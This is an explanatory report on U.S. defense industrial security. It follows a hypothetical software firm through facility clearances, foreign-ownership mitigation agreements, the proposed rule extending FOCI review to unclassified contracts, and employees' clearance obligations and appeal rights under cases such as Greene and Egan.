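A computer system needs its own approval before it can process classified information. Tidewell appoints an information system security manager, who must be cleared for the most sensitive information on the system. The company documents its security controls and submits them to DCSA, whose specialists review them before an official authorizes the system. DCSA counted about 4,550 classified systems in March 2026, after removing duplicate records. Authorization took 64 days on average, against a limit of 90. While it waits, Tidewell cannot process the pump data on its ordinary office computers.

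If a new pilot program works, small companies like Tidewell may soon be able to take classified work without first paying for their own secure facilities. The 2025 defense authorization act created the program, in which a commercial provider runs secure systems that small contractors and universities can use for Secret and Top Secret work. DCSA has also announced a version that stores no data at the user's site.

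### What the company must do afterward

Each classified contract includes a specification of which information is classified and how the company must protect it. The contracting agency can add requirements beyond those in the manual. The need-to-know rule limits the pump data to employees whose tasks on the contract require it. Tidewell's chief executive may be cleared for Secret information and still have no need to read the pump files.

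The Code of Federal Regulations also requires the company to report to the government. It must tell the FBI about possible espionage, sabotage, terrorism or "subversive activities" at any of its locations, and tell DCSA about suspicious contacts with cleared employees and changes in its own ownership. It must also report adverse information about any cleared employee, which is anything that casts doubt on the person's character or ability to protect secrets. The rules forbid reports based on rumor. They also cite court decisions, beginning with *Becker v. Philco* (1967), under which an employee may be unable to sue the company for defamation over a required report.

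The duty to report adverse information makes the company part of the government's system for watching cleared staff. In the Traube affair, an intelligence service gave an employer damaging information about an engineer, whereas American contractors routinely send such information to the government. An important difference from Jungk's nuclear state is that the duty covers people who have chosen cleared work, not the company's other employees or the public.

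If an employee at Tidewell puts a Secret file on an ordinary laptop, the company must immediately begin an inquiry. If the inquiry confirms a loss or compromise, the company promptly reports it to DCSA. The final report names those mainly responsible and describes any discipline and the steps taken to prevent a repeat. The company must have a graduated scale of penalties and track violations so it can recognize a pattern of carelessness.

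Tidewell also inspects itself at least once a year. The senior official then certifies to DCSA in writing that the company has done the inspection and corrected any problems. The certification makes it harder for a chief executive to claim ignorance later, but the process relies on the company to report its own faults.

DCSA conducts its own reviews. Defense Department guidance generally sets them 12 or 18 months apart, according to GAO, but DCSA can change the schedule based on risk. It usually gives notice but may arrive unannounced. Inspectors can examine any area or container the company controls. They can look inside containers that should hold nothing classified only if a company representative is present. They are supposed to avoid intruding unnecessarily on employees' personal belongings. A company that refuses a review cannot keep its clearance.

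### Keeping commercial and classified work apart

Tidewell still wants to sell software to airlines, and its foreign customers will not want the Navy looking through their data. The company can put the submarine work in a separate subsidiary. DCSA assesses a parent and its subsidiary separately. DCSA says it generally processes an American parent as an "excluded parent" when there is no foreign control. The parent still submits its governance papers but agrees not to access the classified information. The subsidiary would have its own cleared officials, secure rooms and authorized computers. The airline business could stay in the parent with uncleared staff.

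A company can also keep both businesses in one legal entity and separate them by person, room and computer network. That is cheaper, but it lets the government see more of the company, since inspectors may examine all areas the company controls. In either case, the rules don't cover most commercial information. For example, after a cyberattack on a cleared defense contractor, the Defense Department can demand access to equipment, but only to determine whether the attacker took information created by or for the department.

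Employees' knowledge is the hardest thing to separate. Suppose one of Tidewell's engineers learns from the classified data that a certain kind of bearing fails in an unexpected way. She isn't allowed to use the discovery in the airline product if that would reveal classified information. But she can't forget it, and a supervisor without access to the data may be unable to tell where an idea came from. Companies can reduce the problem by assigning different engineers to each product, but they then lose some of the benefit of doing both kinds of work.

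A contractor's customers can also create conflicts of interest. GAO reported in 2024 on the national security risks of contractors that consulted for both the American and Chinese governments. Keeping the work in locked rooms and on separate computers does not remove a consultant's incentive to please both clients.

### Losing the clearance

Once Tidewell has a facility clearance, the clearance lasts until the company or the government ends it. The rules distinguish three actions with very different consequences.

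| Action | Cause | New classified contracts | Existing classified contracts | Classified material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invalidation | DCSA suspends the company's good standing, for example over serious security weaknesses | The company may not bid on them or win them | Work may continue if the contracting agency agrees | No automatic duty to return it |
| Revocation | The company cannot or will not protect classified information or follow the rules | None | The company loses access, so classified work stops | The company returns it or disposes of it as instructed |
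| Administrative termination | The company no longer needs access, or asks to leave | None without a new clearance | Usually none remain; if any do, classified work stops | The company returns it or disposes of it as instructed |

Invalidation is the most flexible of the three. It threatens Tidewell's future income while allowing the Navy to keep receiving software it may need. The exception for existing contracts weakens the threat, because if only one company can maintain an important weapon, the contracting agency has a strong reason to let it continue, however poor its security. Revocation is more drastic for both sides because the government loses a supplier and the supplier may lose most of its business.

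Administrative termination implies no wrongdoing. If the shipbuilder cancels the pump project and Tidewell has no other classified work, DCSA can end the clearance after consulting the agencies concerned. Tidewell would need another sponsor to be cleared again.

The regulation's section on facility clearances provides no hearing or appeal for a company whose clearance DCSA refuses or removes. The company can complain to the Information Security Oversight Office about how DCSA runs the program, but on the test of outside review this is much weaker protection than employees have, since they can get a hearing before the government revokes a personnel clearance.

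### What compliance costs

The latest official estimate of industry's costs appears to be for fiscal 2017, when private companies spent $1.49 billion protecting classified information. The government spent $18.39 billion on security classification that year, about twelve times as much.

The industry figure came from a survey of cleared facilities. Officials divided the facilities into five categories, AA to D, and expected 70 to 80 percent of those they asked to respond. According to *Supporting Statement B_ISOO Cost Collection*, they calculated a 95 percent confidence interval and used its upper end as the maximum cost of security labor, so the estimate tends to be high for the facilities surveyed. But the survey seems to have left out facilities that hold no classified material on site, which belong to category E.

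It may also miss the cost of delay. At the March 2026 meeting, a Defense Department official described an Air Force pilot program that shortened the step that gives cleared contractor staff access to intelligence information. The official said it cut processing times by 60 to 80 percent and recovered about $100 million a year in lost billable work. Such a large saving from one step in one military department suggests that waiting costs industry a good deal more than a survey of security staff would show.

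Newer figures cover only small parts of the total. A notice in the Federal Register (2025) estimates that 11,671 respondents spend 35,013 hours a year entering information into DCSA's oversight database, or three hours each. Agencies reported spending $1.5 billion on clearance investigations in fiscal 2021, about $300 million in 2023 and $983 million in 2024, but ISOO could not tell whether spending had changed that much or agencies had counted it differently.

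The standard security agreement does not commit the government to paying any of a company's security costs, though other contracts may allow the company to charge for them. A large contractor can spread the cost of a security department over many contracts, but Tidewell would have to recover the cost of a secure room from one project or ask the shipbuilder for space.

### How voluntary the arrangement is

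Tidewell is legally free to decide whether to seek a clearance. The shipbuilder can propose Tidewell for one, but Tidewell has to submit the papers and sign the agreement, and it can withdraw with 30 days' notice. The 1993 order also provides that officials may inspect a contractor only under "a contract, license, grant, or regulation." The word "regulation" could allow the government to impose some inspections that a company has not agreed to. The current regulation does little of this, since it applies to companies that the government has given access to classified information.

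Leaving classified work becomes harder with time. In its first year, Tidewell could abandon the submarine project and go back to serving airlines. If the Navy work later grew to 70 percent of its revenue, leaving would mean losing that revenue, laying off engineers and writing off secure rooms that no airline would pay for. Tidewell would also have less power to resist new rules. Companies already in the program in 2021 had to accept the added reporting duties or give up their classified business.

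Many suppliers depend on one customer, and a company that makes parts for a single carmaker may have no more freedom than Tidewell. But the carmaker cannot write federal regulations, and its suppliers do not have to report to the government on their employees' character. A company's consent is therefore real at the start but a weaker safeguard later, especially if it has no comparable civilian market.

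Companies still have some influence. The 1993 order created an advisory committee where their representatives sit with officials and push for changes. The industry's working group recently got DCSA to approve a one-hour course on insider threats as an alternative to the agency's five-hour version. Shorter training is not necessarily better, but such bargaining is hard to reconcile with the idea of an all-powerful security state. The bargaining is between the government and employers, though. The order reserves the committee's nongovernment seats for representatives of contractors, licensees and grant recipients, with none set aside for the employees whom the program investigates.

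## Foreign owners and how their influence is contained

Suppose a foreign fund offers to buy part of Tidewell, the software company with the classified pump contract. If the fund's managers can choose Tidewell's directors or cut off its money, they may be able to get a strict security officer replaced or leave the Navy project short of engineers, even if they never ask to see the pump data. Officials call this kind of power foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI), and a company must contain it before it can hold a facility clearance.

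Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a company is under foreign ownership, control, or influence (FOCI) if a foreign interest has enough power over its management or operations to expose classified information to unauthorized people or to harm the company's work on a classified contract. This power counts even if nobody uses it. The definition sets no percentage, so the size of a shareholding does not by itself determine whether the owner has this power. One clause refers to power that a "foreign government" exercises or could exercise, which would leave out private owners if DCSA read it literally. But the parallel rule for government agencies, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Foreign ownership, control, or influence (FOCI)*, uses "foreign interest" in the same place, and the rest of both rules clearly covers private investors.

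DCSA weighs eight factors together:

- any record of espionage against American targets, whether economic or governmental
- any enforcement action against the company for transferring technology without permission
- the record of compliance with American laws and contracts
- the type and sensitivity of the information the company would see
- the source and extent of the foreign influence, traced up through every parent company
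- security agreements between the United States and the country concerned
- any ownership or control by a foreign government
- anything else that suggests a foreign interest could control or influence the company

The factors have no fixed weights, and the last one lets DCSA consider almost anything. DCSA could treat two funds with identical stakes in Tidewell differently if one comes from a close ally and the other from a country that spies on American companies.

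A foreign airline that supplied most of Tidewell's income, or a foreign bank that held most of its debt, could put pressure on the company without owning any shares in it. In such cases, DCSA can ask Tidewell to find other customers, renegotiate or repay a loan, or separate the division that does the classified work.

A company applying for a clearance cannot get one until protective measures are in place. A company that already has a clearance must notify DCSA when it starts negotiating with a foreign buyer, and submit a plan. It can keep working while it negotiates the measures in good faith, as long as nothing indicates that secrets are at risk. DCSA invalidates the clearance if the company refuses to cooperate, and revokes it if no measure would work. The company can appeal a FOCI finding within the government.

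Letting companies work while they negotiate avoids interrupting military contracts, but it leaves a period without safeguards against foreign influence. Congress's auditors reported in 2005 that some contractors had waited months to disclose foreign transactions, and that foreign-owned contractors appeared to have operated for at least six months before any protective measure was in place. The auditors did not show that a foreign owner had obtained secrets in that time, but the government had failed to track how long the exposure lasted.

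### The five instruments

DCSA has five standard instruments for dealing with foreign shareholders. The table runs from the mildest to the most severe.

| Instrument | Who votes the foreign shares | Who sits on the board | What the owner can still decide | What information the company may reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | The owner | The existing directors | What any small shareholder can | No extra limit |
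| Security control agreement | The owner | The owner's representative and at least one cleared American outsider | Business matters, as one voice on the board | No extra limit |
| Special security agreement | The owner | The owner's representatives, in a minority, and cleared American outsiders who outnumber them | Business matters, without a majority | The most sensitive categories only after a further determination |
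| Proxy agreement | American proxy holders | The proxy holders, among others | Only reserved matters, such as a merger or the sale of the company's assets | No extra limit |
| Voting trust | American trustees, who also hold legal title to the shares | The trustees, among others | Only reserved matters, as under a proxy agreement | No extra limit |

Proxy agreements and voting trusts, the severest instruments, allow a company more access than a special security agreement does because they restrict the owner instead of the company. The foreign owner gives up nearly all its power, so officials can treat the company much like an American one. Under a special security agreement, the owner keeps a direct voice in the business, so the government limits what the company can see.

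### Four offers for Tidewell

In the mildest case, the fund buys 7 percent of Tidewell and gets no seat on the board. DCSA may decide that the fund has no significant power and do nothing. If it wants some protection, the natural choice is a board resolution in which Tidewell's directors identify the shareholder, describe its shares and certify that it will not have access to classified information and can effectively be kept away from it. They confirm this every year. The resolution is only a promise, but the directors who make it control the company, and the fund cannot outvote them. If the fund had also lent Tidewell half its working capital, it would have more influence than its 7 percent suggests, and DCSA could demand changes to the loan as well.

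Now suppose the fund buys 25 percent and may appoint one director. A security control agreement fits, and Tidewell must add at least one outside director who is a cleared American citizen, lives in the United States and has had no previous involvement with Tidewell or the fund. Tidewell can still compete for any classified contract. DCSA's judgment matters more here than in the first case, because the fund's influence depends on who owns the rest of the company. If one American family holds the other 75 percent, the fund is clearly a minority partner. If hundreds of small investors hold it and few of them vote, the fund may control the company in practice, and DCSA could insist on a special security agreement.

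The security control agreement also requires a government security committee, as do the three stronger instruments. This is a permanent committee of Tidewell's own board, and no government official sits on it. Its members are the outside directors, proxy holders or trustees, together with any cleared directors who are also company officers. The fund's own representative is normally left out. The committee oversees the protection of classified information and makes sure violations are investigated. Its chairman must agree before management appoints or replaces the facility security officer, so the fund cannot simply have a troublesome one removed. DCSA meets the committee at least once a year, but depends heavily on directors to report the failings of the company they help run. The annual report it receives must describe every act of noncompliance, intentional or not.

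Supplementary plans deal with the daily contact that a board committee cannot watch. A technology control plan sets out badges, escorts and separate work areas for foreign employees and visitors. An electronic communications plan describes which networks the company shares with its foreign owner, and how firewalls and separate email servers protect the rest. Other plans cover shared services and office locations. A company generally cannot share an address with its foreign parent.

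If the fund buys 80 percent, DCSA must choose among three instruments. Under a special security agreement, the fund could set commercial strategy with the other directors, but it could not fill most of the board seats or see the pump data. Because those data are only Secret, Tidewell could keep using them without a further determination. The arrangement depends on outside directors willing to resist an owner with 80 percent of the stock.

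Under a proxy agreement, cleared Americans approved by the government would vote the fund's shares and make nearly all the decisions an owner normally makes, while the fund would keep its right to the profits. A voting trust has the same practical effect but also gives the trustees legal title to the shares. In either case, Tidewell must be able to operate as a business without the fund. The Americans may consult the fund within the terms of the agreement but do not have to follow its wishes. An investor who wants only a return might accept this. A foreign engineering company that wanted to combine Tidewell's software with its own products would lose most of its reason for buying.

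A purchase of this size could also go before the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, an interagency body under the Treasury that reviews foreign acquisitions. The committee's review and DCSA's run in parallel. If DCSA and the parties cannot agree on important terms, DCSA can recommend that the committee open a full investigation.

Finally, the buyer of the 80 percent could be a foreign state. State ownership counts against the company but does not automatically disqualify it. Under the agencies' rule, a proxy agreement or voting trust can negate a foreign government's control. The rule includes no such provision for special security agreements, though it does not forbid them for state owners. A separate statute bars the Defense Department from awarding a contract that requires access to the most sensitive categories of information to a company under a foreign government's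 control, unless the secretary waives the ban. So DCSA might accept a special security agreement for the Secret pump data if the buyer were a close ally, while Top Secret work would probably call for a proxy agreement or voting trust. If the state had a long record of espionage against the United States, DCSA could conclude that no agreement was good enough. Gulf state investors in AI companies would raise the same questions if those companies needed facility clearances.

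DCSA can also make an exception when an owner refuses every measure. If the Navy needed Tidewell badly enough and accepted the risk, DCSA could grant the company limited eligibility for a single, narrowly defined contract, usually only if the owner's country had an industrial security agreement with the United States. This exception does not cover the most sensitive categories when a foreign government owns or controls the company.

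### National interest determinations

Proscribed information consists of Top Secret information, special access programs (projects with extra restrictions on who may know about them), sensitive compartmented information from intelligence sources, communications security material such as codes, and Restricted Data. A company under a special security agreement normally needs a national interest determination before it can see any of this information. The determination is a finding that the company's access is consistent with U.S. national security interests.

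DCSA makes the determination for the Defense Department's contractors, but access to three of the categories also requires another agency's agreement. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence decides on compartmented intelligence, the Energy Department on Restricted Data, and the National Security Agency on communications security. Each has 30 days to answer or ask for more information. An agency can approve access for one contract, a whole program, or all future work in its category. If the Energy Department refused and the others agreed, Tidewell could see everything except Restricted Data, though DCSA would have to consider whether the reason for the refusal cast doubt on the rest of the arrangement. If DCSA itself could not make a favorable finding, it would have to consider another instrument or reassess the company's eligibility.

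Section 842 of Public Law 115-232, the defense authorization act for fiscal 2019, removed this step for companies under special security agreements if all their foreign parents are in countries that American law treats as part of the US defense industrial base. Those countries are now Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. For these companies, Congress replaced a judgment about each company with a general judgment about its parents' country. They must still have outside directors and a security committee.

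Two large contractors show the difference this makes. BAE Systems, Inc., the American subsidiary of the British arms manufacturer, works under a special security agreement, and its British ownership puts it in the group that section 842 was written to help. The Italian company Leonardo, whose largest shareholder is the Italian state, owns most of Leonardo DRS, which has operated under both a proxy agreement and a special security agreement. Italy is a NATO member but is not on the section 842 list, so the exemption does not apply.

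Both companies make sophisticated military equipment for the United States, so foreign ownership is clearly compatible with classified work. This does not prove that the agreements prevent secrets from getting out, because a company can win contracts for years without anyone learning whether its parent has had improper influence. The annual reports that would help outsiders judge are not generally public.

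### Extending the review to unclassified contracts

Until now a company could avoid these requirements by not taking classified work. In May 2026 the Defense Department proposed extending FOCI review to companies with unclassified contracts or subcontracts worth more than $5 million (Federal Register, 2026). Congress had ordered the change in section 847 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2020. The department argued that foreign adversaries had used their influence over uncleared companies to get sensitive information and technology.

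A bidder would have to file Standard Form 328, the disclosure form Tidewell completed for its facility clearance, and give contact details for its foreign beneficial owners. Contracting officers could not award, modify or extend a covered contract unless DCSA's database listed the company as eligible. If the office requesting the goods, advised by DCSA, found a manageable risk, the company would have to agree to protective measures at award and implement them within 90 days. The company would have to report any ownership change that might bring it under foreign influence within three business days.

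For these companies, the definition of FOCI would extend beyond classified information and classified contracts to any foreign power over management that might endanger national security or compromise "sensitive data, systems, or processes." The proposal does not define those words, which also determine how far the rule would reach into ordinary commerce. Commercial products and services are exempt unless a senior official, whom the department has not yet chosen, decides that a contract poses such a risk. If Tidewell sold the Air Force a $6 million license for its standard airline software, the sale would be exempt until that official decided otherwise. *DOD Proposes Expanding FOCI Requirements to Cover Unclassified Contracts* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, notes that the proposal does not explain whether a company could appeal.

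The department estimates that the rule could affect 37,740 companies, but only part of that figure comes from data. An average of 3,774 companies a year won noncommercial awards above $5 million in fiscal 2022 through 2024. Officials multiplied that average by an assumed two bidders for each winner and five subcontractors for each bidder. The result includes subcontractors of losing bidders, who would get no work, but leaves out the bidders. It also assumes that no subcontractor appears twice.

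Commentators often compare the estimate with a figure of about 2,000 for the existing system. The law firm Pillsbury described "a nearly 20-fold expansion." *Got It Covered?* (Friedman, Nagel and colleagues, 2026) gives the 2,000 as the number of FOCI cases, not companies, that DCSA processes in a year, and puts the new workload at about 41,000 cases a year. The exact ratio means little, but the increase is enormous on any of these figures.

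The review would be less strict than the one for cleared companies. Friedman and colleagues explain that a cleared company under FOCI must adopt company-wide protective measures, while the new rule would apply contract by contract and let the department accept a risk without requiring any measures. The difference may shrink in practice, because a company with many contracts might find it easier to adopt one agreement for the whole business, and Pillsbury expects officials to borrow from the existing instruments.

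The industry's main worry is delay. CODSIA (2026), a council of eight trade associations, supports the rule's aim but warns that a backlog at DCSA could hold up contracts even for companies with no identified security problem. It asked the department to let work proceed if a company has filed complete paperwork and DCSA has found no risk that cannot be contained. The council has an interest in lighter rules, but its concern about capacity is reasonable, since GAO reports that DCSA already carries out less than 40 percent of its required contractor inspections.

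The official cost estimates do little to address these concerns. The department expects bidders to spend ten minutes checking their disclosures before each offer, at a total cost of $168,534 a year. It treats the cost of protective measures as outside the scope of the rule. A separate estimate puts the cost of the disclosure form at $7.35 million. Even if the newly affected companies bore all of that, it would come to less than $200 each. This is hard to reconcile with cleared companies' complaint that the form takes months of internal coordination.

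The public comment period closed on July 6, 2026, and the rule was still pending later that month. In May, the law firm Covington expected a final version before the end of the year (*Proposed Rule Issued to Implement Expanded FOCI Disclosure and Risk Mitigation Requirements*, 2026). Congress may widen the rule further. According to Covington's *Congress Considers Further FOCI Reforms as DoW Moves to Expand Disclosure Requirements* (2026), a Senate committee approved a defense bill that would lower the threshold from $5 million to $500,000. As of July, the full Senate had not acted on the bill.

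### Whether the boundary is moving

FOCI review began as a condition of access to classified information, and the proposal would make it a condition of doing substantial business with the Defense Department. The reasoning resembles the pressure Winner described. Once officials guard classified contracts, they begin to see unclassified ones as a gap, and the department's notice calls them "a significant vulnerability." The same argument applies to a $500,000 contract or a commercial sale, so it gives little guidance about where to stop.

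The rule would leave the rest of the security regime unchanged. Newly covered companies would not have to clear their employees, build secure rooms or report on anyone's character, and the rule would impose no duty of silence. It would affect investors far more than workers or the public. Companies could still avoid it by turning down the contracts, although this would be difficult for those that depend on military sales. The pressure for the rule has not been strong enough to prevent delay. Congress passed section 847 in December 2019, and King & Spalding's *The FOCI Requirements Are Coming to Unclassified Defense Contracts* notes that the department originally planned to finish the contractor rule in 2021.

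The expansion is also weak evidence that dangerous technologies make control spread. The department wrote that the risk comes from who owns a company and "not necessarily what is being procured." A construction company with a large contract at an air base could face the same review as a manufacturer of missile parts. Jungk and Ayres expected controls to spread because of what people might do with plutonium, but these controls are spreading because of rivalry with foreign states. That rivalry could lead a government to examine its suppliers' owners even if no supplier made anything dangerous.

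## What clearance demands of employees, and their rights when it is refused

Suppose Tidewell picks one of its engineers for the submarine project. To get a personnel clearance, she must let the government examine parts of her life that her employer has never asked about.

### What the employee accepts

An employee must first prove that she is an American citizen. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, DCSA can make an exception for a foreigner with rare skills that a contract urgently needs, if no suitable citizen is readily available. The exception does not cover Top Secret information, Restricted Data, intelligence or codes, so it would be of little use to a company that relies on foreign-born AI researchers.

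She then completes Standard Form 86, a long questionnaire about her past homes and jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and criminal record. Tidewell's security officer may use her answers only to check that the form is complete and may not share them within the company. Investigators compare the answers with official records and, where necessary, interview people who know her. Tidewell must show them her personnel file and arrange private interviews during working hours. Some agencies also require a polygraph test, whereas at the Kerr-McGee plant that Ayres described, the employer ran the tests itself.

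Officials judge the results against 13 adjudicative guidelines, which cover allegiance to the United States, foreign influence, foreign preference, sexual behavior, personal conduct, finances, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions, criminal conduct, the handling of protected information, outside activities and the use of computers. Access must be "clearly consistent" with national security, so doubts count against the applicant. Some doubts have nothing to do with the applicant's conduct. In a contractor case that began in 2003, the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals (DOHA) considered a naturalized citizen who had fled Vietnam in 1979 and still had four sisters there. It granted the clearance because none of the relatives was an agent of the Vietnamese government or in a position to be exploited by it.

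DCSA can give the engineer a temporary clearance, normally for no more than a year, while the investigation continues. If something unfavorable comes up, DCSA can withdraw the clearance. She cannot appeal the withdrawal because the regulation does not count it as a denial or revocation.

Under the nondisclosure agreement, a cleared employee who is unsure whether something is classified must ask an official before disclosing it. People with access to compartmented intelligence sign a stricter agreement. They must submit anything they write that touches on that intelligence, even fiction, for prepublication review before they show it to anyone without the right clearance. An engineer who sees only Secret pump data has no general duty to submit her writing. In the 1980 case that Shattuck criticized, the Supreme Court let the government take a former CIA officer's profits from a book he had published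 without review, although the government did not claim that the book revealed any secrets.

Other duties last as long as she has the clearance. She must report foreign travel and close, continuing ties with foreigners. The directive that sets these rules also requires her to report cleared colleagues for things like unexplained wealth, alcohol abuse or criminal conduct. For most clearance holders, continuous vetting is replacing the periodic reinvestigation. Computers keep checking public and government records, and officials investigate the alerts triggered by signs of trouble, such as an arrest.

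### How many people have clearances and how long they wait

In October 2022, about 5.4 million people were eligible for access to classified information or for sensitive jobs, according to GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025). About five million of them worked for the Defense Department or for contractors associated with it. GAO gives no separate count for contractor employees, and the total includes people in sensitive jobs who may never see a classified document.

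Even these numbers are uncertain. GAO compared 305 statistics that seven agencies had reported for one quarter of fiscal 2024 with the agencies' own case records, and found that 63 percent were inaccurate or incomplete. Only four of the 28 statistics on how many people were cleared were accurate and complete. GAO did not choose the agencies or the statistics at random, so the error rate may not hold for the whole government, but the seven agencies are responsible for reporting on over 90 percent of cleared people.

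The figures on waiting times were worse, with 36 of 42 inaccurate. DCSA caused most of these errors. Agencies were supposed to exclude the slowest tenth of cases and average the rest, but DCSA also excluded the slowest tenth at each stage, which made every stage look faster than it was. One agency's average for the first stage came out as 28 days instead of 36. The mistake also made the Defense Department appear to have met a target for contractor staff that it had missed.

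DCSA used this method from fiscal 2020 through 2024, so the averages published for those years are too low. They would have been too low even without the error, because they left out the slowest cases and up to 15 days that applicants spend filling in and correcting the form. DCSA says it has since corrected the calculation, and from fiscal 2026 the government's targets cover all cases.

### Greene and the right to a hearing

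The right to a hearing goes back to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Greene v. McElroy* (1959). William Greene was the general manager of an engineering company near Washington and had designed a rocket launcher that the Navy used for years. In 1951 a military board revoked his clearances because he had visited the Russian embassy and associated with Communists in the 1940s. Greene said the Communists were friends of his former wife and he had gone to embassies to sell the company's products. An appeal board heard him and cleared him for Secret work. But in April 1953, without another hearing, the Secretary of the Navy told the company to keep him away from Navy projects. The company had no other work for someone in his position and let him go. His pay fell from $18,000 a year to about $4,400 as an architectural draftsman.

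Greene got a new hearing in 1954 and lost. Board members questioned him about statements by people they did not name, including an old friend who thought Greene had been influenced by his wife's "wild theories". He could not cross-examine these people, and the board had not met them. Boards normally relied on an investigator's summary of what an informant had said. In 1955, a Pentagon official admitted to a Senate subcommittee that such reports could be fourth-hand hearsay.

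The Supreme Court ruled for Greene because neither the president nor Congress had authorized the Defense Department to take away people's jobs without letting them confront their accusers. The justices did not decide whether the Constitution would allow such a program if either had authorized it.

President Dwight Eisenhower issued *Executive Order 10865* (Office of the Federal Register, 1960) in February 1960, and it still governs contractor cases. Under the order, the government cannot finally deny or revoke a contractor employee's clearance until it has given the person written reasons and a chance to reply. Employees can then appear in person with a lawyer, present evidence and cross-examine witnesses against them. A decision against the employee must say how the official ruled on each allegation.

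The order also gave the department some of the authority the Court had found missing. Officials can use statements, without cross-examination, from a secret intelligence informant or from a witness who cannot appear for a reason the department head considers good enough. The employee then gets only a summary, and only the department head can make the final decision to refuse the clearance. Greene's old friends do not seem to have been intelligence informants, so the department would have needed the second exception to prevent their cross-examination. A department head can also skip the whole procedure by deciding that national security does not permit it, and that decision is final.

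### Egan and the limits of judicial review

In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court greatly reduced what courts can do for people who lose a clearance. Thomas Egan was a laborer at a base in Washington State that repaired Trident nuclear submarines. The Navy refused him a clearance because of convictions for assault and illegal possession of a gun, two older convictions he had not disclosed, and past drinking problems. Every job at the base required a clearance, so he lost his job. Egan appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which reviews dismissals of civil servants.

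The Court held that the board could check whether the Navy had followed the required procedures, but not whether it was right to refuse the clearance. The justices wrote that no one has a "right" to a clearance, and that outsiders without the relevant expertise cannot judge a prediction about whether someone will keep secrets. The expertise argument is persuasive for predictions but less so for disputes about facts, such as whether Greene visited an embassy to sell flight simulators, because courts routinely settle questions of that kind.

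Fisher (2009), in *Judicial Interpretations of Egan*, a study for the Law Library of Congress, notes that *Egan* was originally about the meaning of a statute, although officials often cite it to support broad presidential power. The Court said that judges are reluctant to intervene in national security matters "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise," which suggests that Congress could give courts a larger role.

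Egan was a civil servant, but the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, soon applied the ruling to a contractor's employee in *Dorfmont v. Brown* (1990). Linda Dorfmont of Hughes Aircraft had needed a programmer for a defense contract and sent company data to a Bulgarian serving a life sentence in federal prison for his part in an attempted hijacking. She lost her clearance after a four-day hearing and two internal appeals. The court refused to review the decision. It also held that the constitutional guarantee of due process did not apply, because she had no right to a clearance and could still do work that did not require one.

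On this reasoning, contractor employees' right to a hearing comes from Eisenhower's order and the regulations under it, not from the Constitution. Courts can usually make an agency follow its own rules, but a president could rewrite the order.

### Extra scrutiny for gay applicants

Some constitutional claims may still reach a judge. In the 1980s the Defense Department gave gay and lesbian applicants for Secret and Top Secret industrial clearances longer investigations and sent all their cases for further review. Judge Thelton Henderson of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled against the policy in a nationwide class action, *High Tech Gays v. Defense Industrial Security Clearance Office* (1987). He held that the government needed a stronger justification than usual for treating gay people differently.

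The Ninth Circuit reversed that decision in *High Tech Gays v. Defense Industrial Security Clearance Office* (1990). It required only a rational basis for the policy, a test that governments usually pass. The department argued that Soviet intelligence targeted gay people for blackmail, and the court found this sufficient. But because the policy put gay employees' careers at risk, a blackmailer could threaten to expose them to their employer.

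Five years later, President Bill Clinton barred discrimination by sexual orientation in clearance decisions in *Executive Order 12968* (1995, reproduced by the American Presidency Project). The ruling also had consequences for people who had never applied for a clearance. Defenders of California's ban on same-sex marriage later quoted it as a precedent, according to *HTG v DISCO*, a page by High Tech Gays, the group that brought the case. The ban fell, but the episode shows how a legal standard can spread from security cases to the rest of society. Ayres had worried that standards for searches and wiretaps would spread in the same way.

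The courts have not settled which constitutional claims they can hear. A judge in Dorfmont's case wrote separately that the question was still open when officials get their authority from the president. The Federation of American Scientists' *Security Clearance Denials and Constitutional Rights* called it "a recurring source of confusion."

### How contractor employees appeal today

If DCSA proposes to refuse the Tidewell engineer a clearance, it sends her a statement of reasons. She has 20 days to answer under oath and ask for a hearing. The Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals (DOHA)'s *Industrial Security Program* confirms that DOHA decides these cases for contractor staff under Eisenhower's order. DOHA is separate from the agency that investigated her but is still part of the Defense Department.

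The government has to support its allegations with "more than a scintilla" of evidence, a lower standard than the balance of probabilities. The employee then has to show that she should have the clearance anyway. Either side can appeal within 15 days to a board that looks for errors in the judge's decision and accepts no new evidence, according to Mondaq's *DoD Employees, Contractors Can Appeal Security Clearance Decisions*.

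In *DOHA Hearings*, Jones describes a software engineer at a defense contractor who received her statement of reasons in May 2025, testified by video and lost her case in January 2026. The process took 266 days, including a 43-day government shutdown. DOHA publishes no average, so it is hard to say whether that is typical.

The rules for more sensitive access have changed twice in little more than a year. In December 2024 DCSA (2024) began holding its own proceedings for employees, including contractors, whose access to compartmented intelligence it decides. ClearanceJobs' *DoD Clarifies Changes to Security Clearance Due Process Procedures for Certain Groups* (2025) noted that the change did not affect contractors' ordinary clearances. The Pentagon's general counsel ended DCSA's hearings in February 2026. The *Legal Determination* (2026), issued under the Defense Department's new secondary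 name, the Department of War, concluded that an investigating agency could not also conduct the hearings and that DCSA had failed to meet requirements on access to lawyers, witnesses and the evidence.

The memo voided the decisions based on those hearings and sent the cases to DOHA. This helps people who lost unfairly, but DOHA must also review cases that employees won, and it can order a new hearing if it thinks an error probably harmed national security.

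The Air Force, by contrast, abolished hearings in January 2026 for appeals over access to its special access programs, including appeals by contractor staff, and now decides them on paper. Federal News Network's *Air Force ends hearings for SAP appeals, raising due process questions* (2026) quotes the lawyer Dan Meyer, who said it was unclear whether employees would see the evidence against them or be able to reply in writing. If they can, Meyer thought, they may lose little. Otherwise, an engineer with a valid Top Secret clearance could lose access to her project without learning why.

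### Clearances revoked for political reasons

In March 2025 President Donald Trump ordered agencies to revoke the clearances of a list of people that included Joe Biden, Kamala Harris and Hillary Clinton, according to ACLU of DC's *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* (2026). The list also included Mark Zaid, a lawyer who represented whistleblowers. Zaid sued, and in December Judge Amir Ali blocked the order as it applied to Zaid. Ali called the case "the government's retribution against a lawyer," according to Bloomberg Government's *Judge Reinstates Whistleblower Lawyer Zaid’s Clearance* (2025). He found that Zaid was likely to prove that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against him for speech, according to Nonprofit Issues' *DC Court enjoins revocation of security clearance*.

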